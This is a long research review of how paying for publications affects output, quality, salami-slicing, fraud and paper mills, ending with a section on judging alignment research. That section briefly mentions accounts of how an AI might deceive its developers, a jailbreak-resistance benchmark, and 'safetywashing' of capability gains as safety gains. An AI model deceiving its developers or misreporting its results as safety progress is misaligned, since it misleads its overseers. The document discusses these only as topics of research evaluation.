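Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues evaluated the scheme for the association of Norwegian universities in *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (2014), using publication data, a survey of researchers and managers, and interviews with staff at four institutions. Publication points rose by 82% between 2004 and 2012, while citation impact and the choice of journals hardly changed. They found no evidence that researchers had begun to split their studies into more papers, though they thought some individuals might have.

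Aagaard and colleagues judged that the scheme had most likely contributed to this growth, but it was not the only cause. Norwegian output in the Web of Science, a family of indexes that includes the Science Citation Index, was already rising before the scheme began, and research budgets grew sharply during it. The scheme did little to move researchers towards better journals. Among those who published, the average number of level 1 publications rose by 20% and the average number of level 2 publications by only 10%, even though level 2 paid three times as much. The weighting may still have stopped researchers from drifting to weaker journals.

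The money was small, about 2% of the sector's total funding. Each point was also worth less as universities earned more of them, because they were all competing for the same pot. If the pot had stayed the same size, an 82% rise in points would have cut the value of each point by 45%. Output still grew steadily. One likely reason is that universities used the points internally. The designers had warned against judging individuals by them, but many departments set targets for each researcher, compared scores or allocated research resources by points. Aagaard and colleagues thought the points' simplicity, though rightly praised, had made this hard to prevent. They worried that the pressure could harm job satisfaction and, in the long run, change how younger researchers behave.

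The rule for sharing points also moved some money between fields, though nobody had decided that it should. Professors in the humanities earned on average about two and a half times as many points as professors of medicine, who usually write in larger teams, and a point was worth the same amount of money in every field.

Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, compared Norway with Australia and concluded that Norway's weighting of publications explained the difference in results. Van den Besselaar and Sandström replied in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) that the evidence in the comparison contradicted this. This dispute depends partly on the earlier one, because if van den Besselaar's team is right that the Australian formula never lowered quality, the Norwegian weighting had no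 decline to prevent. The two countries also introduced their schemes a decade apart and with very different research budgets, so even a real difference in results might have nothing to do with the weighting.

Denmark adopted the Norwegian scheme with few changes, although it did not have the same problem. Danish research was already among the most cited in the world, and the Technical University of Denmark asked why the country should pay for international publications that its researchers were producing anyway. The university also thought it was losing out to universities that produced more but weaker papers. Schneider found that, in science and technology, it actually gained more from the scheme than any other university, though it would have done even better under one based on citations.

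Finland has had a dispute much like Australia's. Janne Pölönen and Otto Auranen argued that national incentives had not pushed Finnish researchers to sacrifice quality for quantity. Poropudas, in *Miksi suomalaisen tutkimuksen tuottavuus kasvoi, mutta laatu heikentyi?* (Why did the productivity of Finnish research grow but its quality decline?), repeated their study and got nearly the opposite result.

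### Chinese universities paid authors in cash

The Australian and Norwegian governments paid universities, but many Chinese universities paid authors directly. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected 168 documents on the rewards at 100 universities between 1999 and 2016. A paper in a Web of Science journal earned its authors from US$30 to US$165,000, and the average reward had been rising for ten years. The universities with the most resources could offer the largest rewards.

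These documents show what universities promised, but not how researchers responded. Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) studied the response at the journal *Science* from 2000 to 2009, in work summarised by the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen. They compared authors from countries that reward publication in different ways, accounting for changes over time and in national research funding.

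| Reward for publishing | Where it is common | Change in submissions | Change in papers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus to the author | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | No increase |
| Funding for the author's department | United Kingdom | +24% | No increase |
| Promotion, tenure or a higher salary | United States, Canada | +12% | +34% |

The cash bonuses seem to have encouraged researchers to send *Science* papers with a small chance of success, since an author loses little by trying and could win a large bonus. Editors and reviewers do most of the work of turning those papers down. Promotion and tenure were the only rewards associated with more papers in the journal. A promotion committee usually looks at years of work, so a researcher gains less from one lucky acceptance and more from becoming a better scientist. The comparison can't establish that this is the reason, because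 countries that pay cash differ from the United States and Canada in many other ways, including how much experience their researchers have of writing for international journals. It also covers only one journal, so it doesn't measure what the same authors published elsewhere.

Authors at Chinese institutions published about 120,000 papers in Science Citation Index journals in 2009 and 450,000 in 2019, according to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020). Critics blamed the cash rewards for weak papers and fraud. But Liu's *China's SCI-indexed publications* (2020) found that the impact of Chinese papers was rising too, although it still lagged behind that of other major countries. China was also spending more on research and training far more researchers, and nobody has separated the effect of the bonuses from the effect of that expansion.

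In February 2020 the Chinese science and education ministries ordered institutions to stop paying bonuses for journal papers and to stop hiring or promoting people solely on the number of their papers or citations. The ministries told universities to rely more on expert judgement and to give credit for work in Chinese journals. Universities that kept the old rewards would lose funding for special projects. Some researchers feared that expert judgement would favour people with good connections, and others complained that the ministries had not explained in detail what should replace the old system.

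The ban seems to have changed little at first. Shu and Larivière (2022), in *China's Research Evaluation Reform*, concluded that researchers had not changed their publication practices. A Times Higher Education headline quoted a description of the reform as "little more than PR exercise". Many papers from 2020 and 2021 came from projects that began before the ban, so two years may have been too short to see a change. A more worrying possibility is that the ban removed only part of the incentive. Chinese researchers had needed indexed papers to get degrees, jobs and grants as well as bonuses, and universities may still have valued those papers when hiring.

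### Which journals count?

A funder that pays by the paper has to decide which journals qualify, and the weakest of these are usually the easiest way to earn the money. Australia automatically accepted any journal in the main citation indexes and required universities to prove that other journals used peer review. Norway leaves the decision to committees of researchers, who have removed several open-access journals of doubtful quality, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Norway*. But many Norwegian researchers told Aagaard and colleagues that the process was opaque and that special interests sometimes swayed it.

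South Africa is the usual example of an approved-journal list that is too generous. Its government pays universities a subsidy for articles in listed journals, and Johann Mouton and Astrid Valentine set out to measure how many South African articles had appeared in predatory journals, which are low-quality journals funded by authors' fees. A university has no financial reason to object to such a journal while it is on the list. A count of these articles can't show that the subsidy caused them, because researchers in countries without subsidies also publish in predatory journals, but it does indicate how much of the subsidy may be going to work that nobody has checked.

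### Citations can be gamed too

Some critics of publication counts would pay for citations instead. *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior* (2018) argues that if Australia had paid universities for the total impact of their papers, researchers would have had no reason to write papers of little value. This works only if citations are hard to get without doing good research, and Italy's experience casts doubt on that.

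In 2011, the Italian government began a national assessment of universities. Reviewers score each university on a few publications per professor, and give full marks only to work in the top 20% by international standards. The assessment decided 13% of the universities' core funding in 2013 and later 25% (Abramo and D'Angelo, 2021, *The different responses of universities to introduction of performance-based research funding*). A separate system decides who may become a professor or sit on the committees that choose professors. Candidates have to pass numerical thresholds, some based on citations.

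In *Performance-based incentives, research evaluation systems and the trickle-down of bad science*, the economist Alberto Baccini plotted the records of several senior professors who had qualified for these committees. Their citations jumped soon after the thresholds came in. Researchers can raise their numbers by citing their own earlier papers or agreeing to cite one another. Baccini chose the examples to illustrate his argument, so they do not show how common these practices are.

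He also quotes a member of Italy's evaluation agency, who said that one head of department wrote to colleagues to make sure that people with too few publications became co-authors on other people's papers. The rules of the national assessment encouraged this. A university lost half a point for every publication it failed to submit, but a professor could submit only three, so a productive professor's extra papers didn't help the department unless a colleague could submit them as a co-author.

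Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) found that more of the citations to Italian research were coming from within Italy. *Science of science* lists this among the possible effects of performance-based funding. Researchers who cite one another to meet a target would produce this pattern, but so, to some extent, would a growing research community with more colleagues to cite. A funder can remove some of the distortion by excluding self-citations, but groups of colleagues who exchange citations are much harder to detect.

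Both sides of the dispute over Australia use citations to judge quality. Citation counts are probably a fair guide there, because Australia's formula paid for papers, not citations, and so gave researchers little reason to manipulate the counts. Citations are a poorer guide under schemes that reward them, because of Goodhart's law.

### Where quality rose as well

Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo (2019) looked at 18 countries with performance-based funding and found that the average impact of papers rose. The number of papers also rose, but only for a time, and the share in high-impact journals barely changed. Abramo and D'Angelo, who report these results, consider them hard to interpret because it is nearly impossible to control for everything else that changed in each country. Some of these schemes rely on expert panels rather than paper counts, so the results are weak evidence about paying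 by the paper.

No study from the past few years has isolated the effect of paying researchers for output, but two help to interpret the older evidence. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) examined education research grants from the US National Science Foundation, which pays for proposed projects, not papers. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among funded researchers with the change among others over the same period. Funded researchers published more in all four of the agency's education divisions. Their papers did not get more citations or appear in more-cited journals, and in three divisions citations per paper clearly fell. So an ordinary grant can also raise volume without raising average impact, a pattern critics usually blame on counting papers. Researchers with more money may write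 up results they would otherwise have left unpublished.

Gareev and Peker studied Russian regions from 2009 to 2021 and found evidence for both sides of the Australian dispute. Regions tended to publish more per researcher when their papers had a higher citation impact, as van den Besselaar and colleagues would expect. But they tended to publish less when a larger share of their papers appeared in top-quarter journals, and more when a larger share appeared in unranked journals, as Butler would expect. These associations don't show the effect of a payment rule, but they do show that a funder can reach different conclusions about quality depending on whether it looks at citations or journals.

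Paying for output brought the clearest gains among researchers and universities that had published little. In Norway, the number of researchers who published grew much faster than the research staff, and small institutions gained ground on the large universities. In Italy, Abramo and D'Angelo compared about 31,000 professors from 2007–2011 with about 28,000 from 2013–2017. The gap between universities narrowed, mainly because the lowest performers improved a lot. Abramo and D'Angelo measured each university's productivity by citations as well as papers, so the change was not just in volume. They compared only relative positions, however, so they cannot say whether Italian research as a whole improved. Some of the weakest universities may have risen because they had been unlucky in the first period, though luck alone would not narrow the gap.

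Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, all five of the former Australian institutes of technology in Butler's data increased their share of papers in the most-cited quarter of journals by at least 56%, and Queensland University of Technology tripled its share. At four of the five, output in less-cited journals grew even faster, so the average paper appeared in a weaker journal even though these universities were producing far more good work. It is unclear how much of this was due to the funding formula, because the five had only recently become universities and were building up their research staff.

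A funder who wants more good papers from such places may well accept a lower average. By 2014, though, Aagaard and colleagues thought that Norway no longer had much of a problem with volume. They thought its remaining weakness was impact, which counting publications would not necessarily fix. Norway stopped using publication points to fund its universities in 2025, according to Kanalregisteret's *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024). It still counts their papers for statistics and uses the points to fund hospitals and research institutes.

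## Does pressure to publish lead to sliced papers and misconduct?

Many researchers admit to slicing their papers, and those who feel more pressure to publish admit to slightly more questionable practices in general. Nobody has shown that the pressure causes either slicing or misconduct. The best evidence on misconduct is a correlation, in which misconduct seems to be more common in countries where authors receive cash for papers, but not in countries where papers affect promotions or university budgets. Most of what we know about why people slice papers or buy fake ones comes from interviews, confessions and advertisements.

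### When is it wrong to split a study?

Researchers often publish several papers from one project for reasons Bornmann considers legitimate. A team that follows 10,000 people for 20 years will study many diseases, and nobody would want all the results in one paper. A new method may interest people who have no use for the data the team tested it on.

Splitting work into several papers becomes salami-slicing when the papers really answer one question. It does most harm when the authors don't mention the other papers. For example, if two papers on a drug report on the same 200 patients, someone pooling the evidence may count 400 patients and trust the result too much.

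Editors who suspect slicing can run software that compares a manuscript with published papers, but it misses reworded papers and flags methods sections reused for good reason. A better clue is a shared sample, such as two papers with the same number of patients from the same hospital in the same months, though someone has to read both papers to notice it. Another possible sign is that papers in a field are getting shorter, since thinner slices should fill fewer pages. But length also depends on journals' page limits and on how much authors move to online appendices. These signs don't show why authors split their work, so much of the evidence on slicing comes from asking researchers.

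### What researchers say about slicing

*Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2018 survey of 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in Austria, Croatia, the UK and the US. Each respondent saw nine statements from a list of 25 questionable practices and rated how many of their own recent papers involved each one. Among those who saw the statement on salami-slicing, 44% of those in Denmark and 46% of those in the other countries admitted to it. Two earlier surveys of single fields had found about 20%.

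These figures include anyone who had sliced even once. Across all 25 practices, the estimated share of papers affected averaged about a third of the share of people who admitted to the practice. If slicing fits that average, it affected about 15% of the respondents' recent papers.

Even that is uncertain, because only 22% of invited researchers in Denmark and 4% elsewhere completed the survey. Respondents also thought the practices were about four times as common in their field as in their own papers, so they either underreported their own use or overestimated other people's.

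Denmark had by then adopted Norway's system of publication points, while the US had no such national scheme. If national formulas were the main reason for slicing, we would expect more of it in Denmark. The similar answers weakly suggest that researchers slice papers because they need a good publication list, whatever the formula, but too few people outside Denmark replied to support a firm conclusion.

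Among the working conditions in the survey, perceived pressure was the strongest predictor of questionable practices overall. Danish respondents reported questionable practices in about 11% to 14% of their recent papers, depending on their type of research. For someone who felt more pressure than about five in six colleagues, the figure was 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points higher. It was lower by about the same amount in departments that took research quality and integrity seriously. Pressure therefore seems to matter, but not much more than colleagues' habits do.

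For *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy*, Heuritsch (2018) interviewed nine people at Leiden University's observatory, from master's students to faculty, for 80 to 100 minutes each. They cared about finding the truth, but they had to publish to stay in the field. Heuritsch concluded that this pressure led to premature papers, work that others found hard to read or replicate, less willingness to take on risky projects, and slicing, which the report calls "publishing in instalments".

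Dutch astronomers published and were cited two to three times as much as the world average, so a funder who looked only at these usual measures would have had no reason to worry about Leiden. But nine interviews at one institute can't show how common the problems are.

Heuritsch (2021), in *Reflexive Behaviour*, surveyed astronomers around the world and received 3,509 responses. Perceived publication pressure explained 10% of the variation in misconduct, which here includes questionable practices as well as fabrication. That is a correlation of about 0.3, so most of the variation comes from other causes and errors in the answers. Heuritsch also describes interviews in which astronomers reported slicing papers, cutting corners or choosing easy projects because committees consider paper counts when awarding grants and telescope time.

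These surveys all measure the pressure people say they feel. Someone who has cut corners has a motive to report a lot of pressure, because pressure makes the conduct easier to excuse. The correlation could therefore exist even if pressure had no effect on conduct.

### Are researchers publishing more than they used to?

If growing pressure had led researchers to slice their work into more and more papers, each of them should be publishing more than earlier generations did. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, tested this on 41,427 researchers in North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. They counted each person's papers over the first 15 years of their publishing career, and included only researchers with at least three initials to avoid confusing people with similar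 names.

Researchers put their names to more papers than before, but their number of co-authors grew faster. Fanelli and Larivière therefore divided each researcher's number of papers by their average number of co-authors. Someone with 20 papers and an average of four co-authors scores 5, the same as someone with 10 papers and an average of two. By this measure, output fell over the century, and since 1980 it has been flat or falling in most disciplines.

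They also counted first-author papers alone. In most fields, the first author is the person who did most of the work. Researchers who started in 1998 had about two fewer first-author papers after 15 years than those who started in 1950. In chemistry and earth science, the number has instead risen by about two since 1980.

First-author output also tripled in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Fanelli and Larivière think researchers in southern Europe moved from national journals to the international ones that the database covers, partly because of government policy. Spain's bonus for articles in prestigious journals would have encouraged this.

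Fanelli and Larivière conclude that fears of a surge in sliced and trivial papers are wrong or at least exaggerated. They suspect that researchers respond to pressure mainly by joining more collaborations, because each co-author usually gets full credit for the paper. A funder who counts papers can reduce this incentive by dividing the credit among co-authors, as Norway did with its publication points.

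Fanelli and Larivière's findings do not rule out slicing. A study may take more work now than it did in 1950, so a researcher might finish four studies in the time that used to be enough for eight, write two papers on each, and publish the same total. They find this unlikely, because researchers would have to be writing papers that are both fewer and poorer. Their sample left out people who stopped publishing within 15 years and included nobody who started after 1998. They also did not compare researchers whose universities paid by the paper with others, so the findings do not show how a formula like Australia's affects individuals.

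Larivière and Costas (2016), in *How Many Is Too Many?*, studied 28 million researchers who published between 1980 and 2013. On average, researchers with more papers had a larger share of them among the most cited 1%. If prolific researchers were mostly slicing their work, we would expect the opposite. But they may also have more money, larger teams and more talent, so the pattern doesn't show that pushing someone to publish more will improve their work.

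### Retractions record only the fraud that people catch

Misconduct is harder to study than slicing because the people responsible hide it. Many studies have relied on retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper, usually because of misconduct. But a paper is retracted only if a reader notices the problem, an editor takes it up, and often a university investigates. A country where nobody investigates will have few retractions, however much fraud there is.

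Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015) argue in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* that retractions have grown only because more journals now issue them, so the growth is not evidence that fraud has increased. They also found that authors in countries with misconduct policies had more retractions each, probably because investigators who found one bad paper then checked the author's other work. A good policy can therefore discourage fraud and still raise the number of retractions per offender.

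Fanelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing 611 retracted papers, from notices published in 2010 and 2011, with the papers printed immediately before and after each one in the same issue. A journal's general willingness to retract can't explain why it retracted one paper and not its neighbours.

Fanelli and colleagues did the same with 2,226 papers that had received corrections, which they took as a sign of integrity because nobody forces authors to correct small mistakes. They then studied one author of each paper, either the one with the most retractions or, if nobody had more than one, the first or last author.

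Authors of retracted papers tended to be earlier in their careers and to have fewer publications and citations than authors of the neighbouring papers. Highly cited authors were more likely to have corrected a paper. Fanelli and colleagues concluded that their results largely contradict the belief that pressure to publish is a major cause of misconduct.

That conclusion is too strong, because a long publication list doesn't mean that the author is under pressure. Someone who writes ten papers a year easily meets a target of two. The pressure is greatest for someone with one paper and a contract about to end. If that person invents the data for a second paper, they will appear in the study as an unproductive author who cheated, even though the target was the motive.

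The higher risk among junior researchers fits this explanation, but Fanelli and colleagues found no sign that output mattered differently for juniors than for seniors. They also point out that juniors may be less able to defend themselves against an accusation. The few authors with many retractions, by contrast, were among the most productive and published in mediocre journals.

### Searching every paper for copied images

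Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang avoided the problem of detection by searching 20,621 biomedical papers by eye for images that appeared more than once, whether or not anyone had complained about the papers. In *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis* (2018), they joined Fanelli, Costas and colleagues to analyse the 8,138 of those papers that *PLoS ONE* published in 2013 and 2014.

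About 4% of these papers (346) contained a problematic duplicated image. In 83, the same image simply appeared twice, probably by mistake. In 186, someone had shifted, rotated or flipped the copy, and in 77 someone had cut, patched or otherwise altered it. Fanelli and colleagues compared each paper with two papers without such duplicates from the same journal and period, and they registered their plan in advance.

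They predicted that risk factors for misconduct would be linked to the moved and altered images but not to the simple duplicates, and this is largely what they found. This suggests that many of the moved and altered images were faked deliberately.

In both studies, Fanelli and colleagues grouped countries by how they reward publication, using the classification Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan developed to study submissions to *Science*.

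| Reward for publishing | Countries | Retracted papers | Moved or altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash to the author | China, South Korea, Turkey | More likely in one of two main analyses | More likely |
| The author's career | Germany, Spain, US | No more likely | No more likely, perhaps less |
| Funding for the university | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway, UK | Less likely in one of two main analyses | No more likely, perhaps less |

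Misconduct was thus more common where authors received cash, by two measures. But only three countries paid cash, and they differ from the rest in many ways. India is not in the cash group, yet the odds of a moved or altered image were nearly five times as high for first authors there as for those in the US, and about three times as high for those in China. Cash can't be the whole explanation, and it may not be a cause at all. Fanelli and colleagues suggest that cash bonuses may reflect the values of research communities that also encourage carelessness or misconduct.

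Authors in Germany and Australia were more likely than those in the US to have a paper retracted, but if anything less likely to have a suspicious image. The image differences were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance. The two measures may also disagree because universities in some countries investigate more cases, which would raise the number of retractions but not the number of copied images.

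The image study also produced one result that supports the pressure hypothesis. Among first authors in western Europe and the rich English-speaking countries, those who published at a higher rate were more likely to have a suspicious image. Fanelli and colleagues say this may be the first direct support for the hypothesis, or a false positive from running many tests. Their study covers only one journal and one type of fakery, so it would miss a researcher who invented a table of numbers.

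### Anonymous confessions

Surveys can reveal undetected misconduct if people answer honestly. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) received complete answers from 6,813 academic researchers in the Netherlands for *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*. They asked about fabrication and falsification using a randomised response technique, which uses chance to conceal each person's answer.

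In a simple version, each respondent secretly rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a one says yes regardless, and everyone else tells the truth. A yes then proves nothing about the person who gave it, but the researchers know that about a sixth of all respondents said yes because of the die. If 20% say yes in total, about 4% of the people who answered truthfully must have said yes. This method protects respondents but makes the estimates less precise, because chance affects the answers.

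In the Dutch survey, 8.3% of respondents said they had fabricated or falsified something in the previous three years, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.2% to 10.3%. About half said they frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices, a list that did not include salami-slicing. The most common practices were leaving valid negative results unpublished and saying too little about a study's flaws.

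Gopalakrishna and colleagues compared people who felt different amounts of publication pressure, adjusting for field, rank, gender and other working conditions. The odds of frequent questionable practices were 22% higher for each standard deviation increase in pressure. For an average respondent, that is a rise in probability from about 51% to 56%.

The odds of fabrication or falsification were 9% higher, but the confidence interval ran from 25% lower to 59% higher. The survey therefore doesn't show whether pressure goes with more misconduct or less. This is not evidence that pressure has no effect, because misconduct is so rare, and the protected answers so noisy, that even a survey this large could easily miss a moderate effect.

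Fear of being caught had a clearer link with misconduct. The odds of fabrication or falsification were more than a third lower for each standard deviation increase in how likely people thought reviewers were to notice questionable practices. Honest people may have more faith in reviewers, but the result is consistent with checks preventing misconduct. A funder might therefore reduce fraud more by checking work than by trying to make researchers feel less pressure.

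Other surveys have found much less misconduct. In *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter*, a study of PhD candidates in Norway between 2010 and 2020, about 1% admitted to serious misconduct. About 1.5% said they had felt pressure to commit it, but 12.8% had faced unethical pressure over who was listed as an author or in what order. This fits Fanelli and Larivière's suspicion that pressure to publish distorts author lists more than it distorts data. Norway had been paying universities by publication points since 2006, so the survey can't show whether the scheme made things better or worse.

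### Paper mills

A researcher who needs a paper can also buy one from a paper mill, a business that produces fake manuscripts and sells places in the author list. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, a 2026 article by a journal's editor-in-chief, the first and last places cost the most because they carry the most prestige, and the price rises once a journal has accepted the paper. Mills used to employ people with PhDs to write the manuscripts, and now also use AI.

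Seifert (2021), in *How Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology deals with fraudulent papers from paper mills*, writes that for more money, a mill will submit the manuscript, revise it and handle all correspondence with the journal, so the customer may never need to read the paper.

*Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021), a study of a mill based in Russia, adds that mills find co-authors and make sure the paper appears in international databases. The mills charge far more than genuine editing services, so their customers must be paying for more than help with the writing.

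*BuyTheBy* (2026), a collection of 18,710 paper mill advertisements with 51,812 dated prices, gives an idea of the size of the trade. The advertisements average nearly three prices each, as one would expect if sellers charge separately for each place in the author list or change their prices over time.

Requiring a certain number of papers for a degree or promotion creates demand for bought ones. Such a threshold can make a single paper worth far more than a publication bonus would. Suppose a hospital promotes doctors who have published three papers, and the promotion raises their salary by $4,000 a year. A doctor with two papers would then gain $4,000 a year from a third, and nothing more from a fourth. A doctor with no time for research may well pay $1,000 for that third paper. A bought paper would be much less useful if the hospital read the papers and discussed them with the candidate,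 because the candidate might know little about it.

Editors' accounts and paper mills' pricing both support this explanation, but nobody has tested it by comparing the mills' sales before and after an employer changed its rules.

Paper mills appear to be growing quickly. Richardson, Hong and colleagues estimated in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (2025) that the number of suspected paper mill products doubles every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature doubles every 15. At those rates, suspected fakes would grow about a hundredfold in ten years and the literature by about 60%. Growth that fast can't continue for long, and some of it may reflect better detection, since the count includes only papers that someone suspects.

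Some paper mills seem to have help inside the journals. At *PLoS ONE*, 0.25% of the editors handled 30% of the articles that the journal later retracted. That concentration is hard to explain by bad luck alone, though an honest editor could happen to work in a field that the mills target. *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson et al., 2025) argues that some editors colluded with authors to publish problematic articles in large numbers. It also identifies brokers who connect authors with cooperative editors.

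A funder therefore can't assume that a paper is genuine because a reputable journal published it. Singer (2025) adds in *Confronting the inevitable* that fake papers are becoming almost free to produce while peer review stays expensive. He proposes using software to look for suspicious ties between authors and editors.

### What would show that pressure causes misconduct?

All of these studies compare people or countries that differ in many ways besides pressure. To show cause and effect, researchers need a case in which the incentive changes suddenly and little else does.

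In 2013 a leading Chinese university tightened its rules for claiming expenses from research grants, and the average monthly amount that lead researchers claimed fell by 35%. The fall coincided with the new rules, so a slow trend is unlikely to explain it. Some of the claims that disappeared were probably improper, but the extra paperwork may also have put off honest researchers, and a national campaign against corruption was under way at the time. The case is about money rather than fake data, but it suggests that stricter rules can change researchers' conduct within months.

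Researchers could test the effect of cash bonuses in a similar way, using China's 2020 ban on them. They would search for copied images in every paper that a sample of universities published in the years before and after the ban. Counting retractions would work less well, because journals often retract papers years later and only when somebody complains. The sample would need to include universities that never paid bonuses, since China's research system was changing in many other ways at the same time. If copied images became rarer at the universities that had to stop paying, but not at the others, that would be good evidence that the bonuses had encouraged fraud.

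## Do these findings apply to alignment research?

The studies described so far covered universities, national research systems and journals in older fields, and none singled out alignment researchers. Alignment research differs in ways that affect how well the findings apply. Its results are often harder to judge. Its funders have no formula that pays by the paper, so any pressure to publish comes through grants and jobs. Papers also take much less work to write with AI than they did when Australia began counting them.

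### Experiments, proofs and arguments

In the fifth essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether humans could tell good alignment research from bad if AI systems produced it. The distinctions he drew also help funders judge human researchers.

Researchers can check some alignment work by experiment. If a team reports that a training method makes a model cheat less on coding tests, another team can rerun the test, try a different model, and work out what else should be true if the first team's explanation is right. Carlsmith thinks this is much like biology or physics, where experts have often ended up agreeing. Other alignment work relies on proofs. Mathematicians are good at finding mistakes in one another's proofs, but a correct proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and it's possible that no real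 AI system satisfies them.

People can check the rest of this research only by reasoning and arguing about it. In 2018, for example, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. AI systems were then too weak for a good test, so readers had to judge the idea on the argument alone. Other examples are accounts of how an AI might come to deceive its developers, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research and compares it to philosophy and futurism, where disagreements are common and hard to resolve.

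Paper counts are least reliable for judging conceptual research. Another team that builds on a wrong experimental result has a fair chance of discovering the error, and a funder can then discount the paper. A weak argument may never be exposed so clearly, so the paper continues to count in its author's favor. Essays are also quicker to produce in large numbers because they need no computing power. And a count gives the same credit to a document that changes what a hundred other people work on as to one that influences nobody.

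Audits like those Barnett and colleagues simulated would not help much with conceptual alignment research. They depend on auditors recognising an error, and two competent auditors may disagree about whether an argument contains one. A funder who deducted points anyway would be penalising people for disagreeing with the auditor.

Carlsmith relies on his general impression of how well people have judged different kinds of research, not on data. The boundaries between these kinds also move, since researchers can now test ideas like debate on real models. But his view fits the state of the field, where he reports that some people consider conceptual work almost the only kind that matters and others consider it irrelevant. A funder who asks one expert for a verdict may therefore mostly learn which camp the expert belongs to.

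Carlsmith also points out that people rarely judge work by its content alone. They trust a colleague partly because they have seen them honestly trying to get things right. A funder who can't tell whether an argument is correct can still find out whether its author looks for objections and admits mistakes, which a publication list does not show.

### Safety scores that rise without safety research

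Some alignment work produces a single number, such as how often a model gives dishonest answers. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many of these numbers mostly measure how capable a model is, so paying for better numbers may not spare funders the difficulties of judgement.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best separates the models. This combination, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation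 means that more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | The model isn't fooled by questions chosen to trip models up | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench | Another AI model rates its conversation highly | 78.7% |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers to those of other models | 62.1% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
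| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. MT-Bench, which researchers have used to measure alignment with human preferences, therefore measures general ability about as well as those benchmarks do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability or to the computing power used in training.

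This allows safetywashing, the paper's term for presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. Suppose a team reports that its model's score on a preference benchmark rose from 60 to 75 during a grant. If the team also switched to a larger model in that time, the switch may account for the whole rise. The funder could find out by asking for the larger model's score without the team's method.

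Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule of this kind would last. Earlier researchers designed measures of robustness that took capability into account, but later work drifted back to measures that did not. Ren and colleagues would prefer benchmarks whose scores do not improve with capability. Measures of calibration, for example, differ in this respect. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The Brier score, a common measure, also improves when a model gets more answers right, while RMS calibration error measures only whether the confidence is justified. A funder who pays for improvements in the Brier score may be paying for a more capable model rather than a better-calibrated one.

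The correlations come from models available in 2024, and they can change. Ren and colleagues think ANLI may have measured something distinct from general ability in earlier models and only later come to track it. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would have a low correlation too.

They name grant applications as one cause of safetywashing, alongside public relations and the habit of treating anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety work. They did not measure how often applicants do it, but the motive is clear and has no close counterpart in the older studies. Australia paid for papers regardless of topic, so nobody gained by relabelling them. In alignment, the label can determine whether a project is eligible for funding.

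### Work that yields something to show

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) argued that most of the field works on easy problems because those produce results. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to another kind of work. Bob works on debate and gets some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, even though nobody can easily measure whether they make AI safer.

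As in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, nobody has to cheat or even respond to the money. In an invented example, a funder supports 100 researchers, 50 on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. In each grant period, a fifth of those on hard problems and four-fifths of those on easy problems produce something to show. The funder renews only these people and fills the empty places with newcomers, half of whom choose hard problems. After one round, 35 people work on hard problems. After two, about 28 do, and the number eventually settles at 20.

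If the funder also renewed half of the people with nothing to show, whichever kind of problem they worked on, the number on hard problems would fall more slowly but still settle at 20, because people would leave both kinds of work at half the previous rate. To keep more people on hard problems, the funder would have to judge that work by a different standard or recruit more people to do it.

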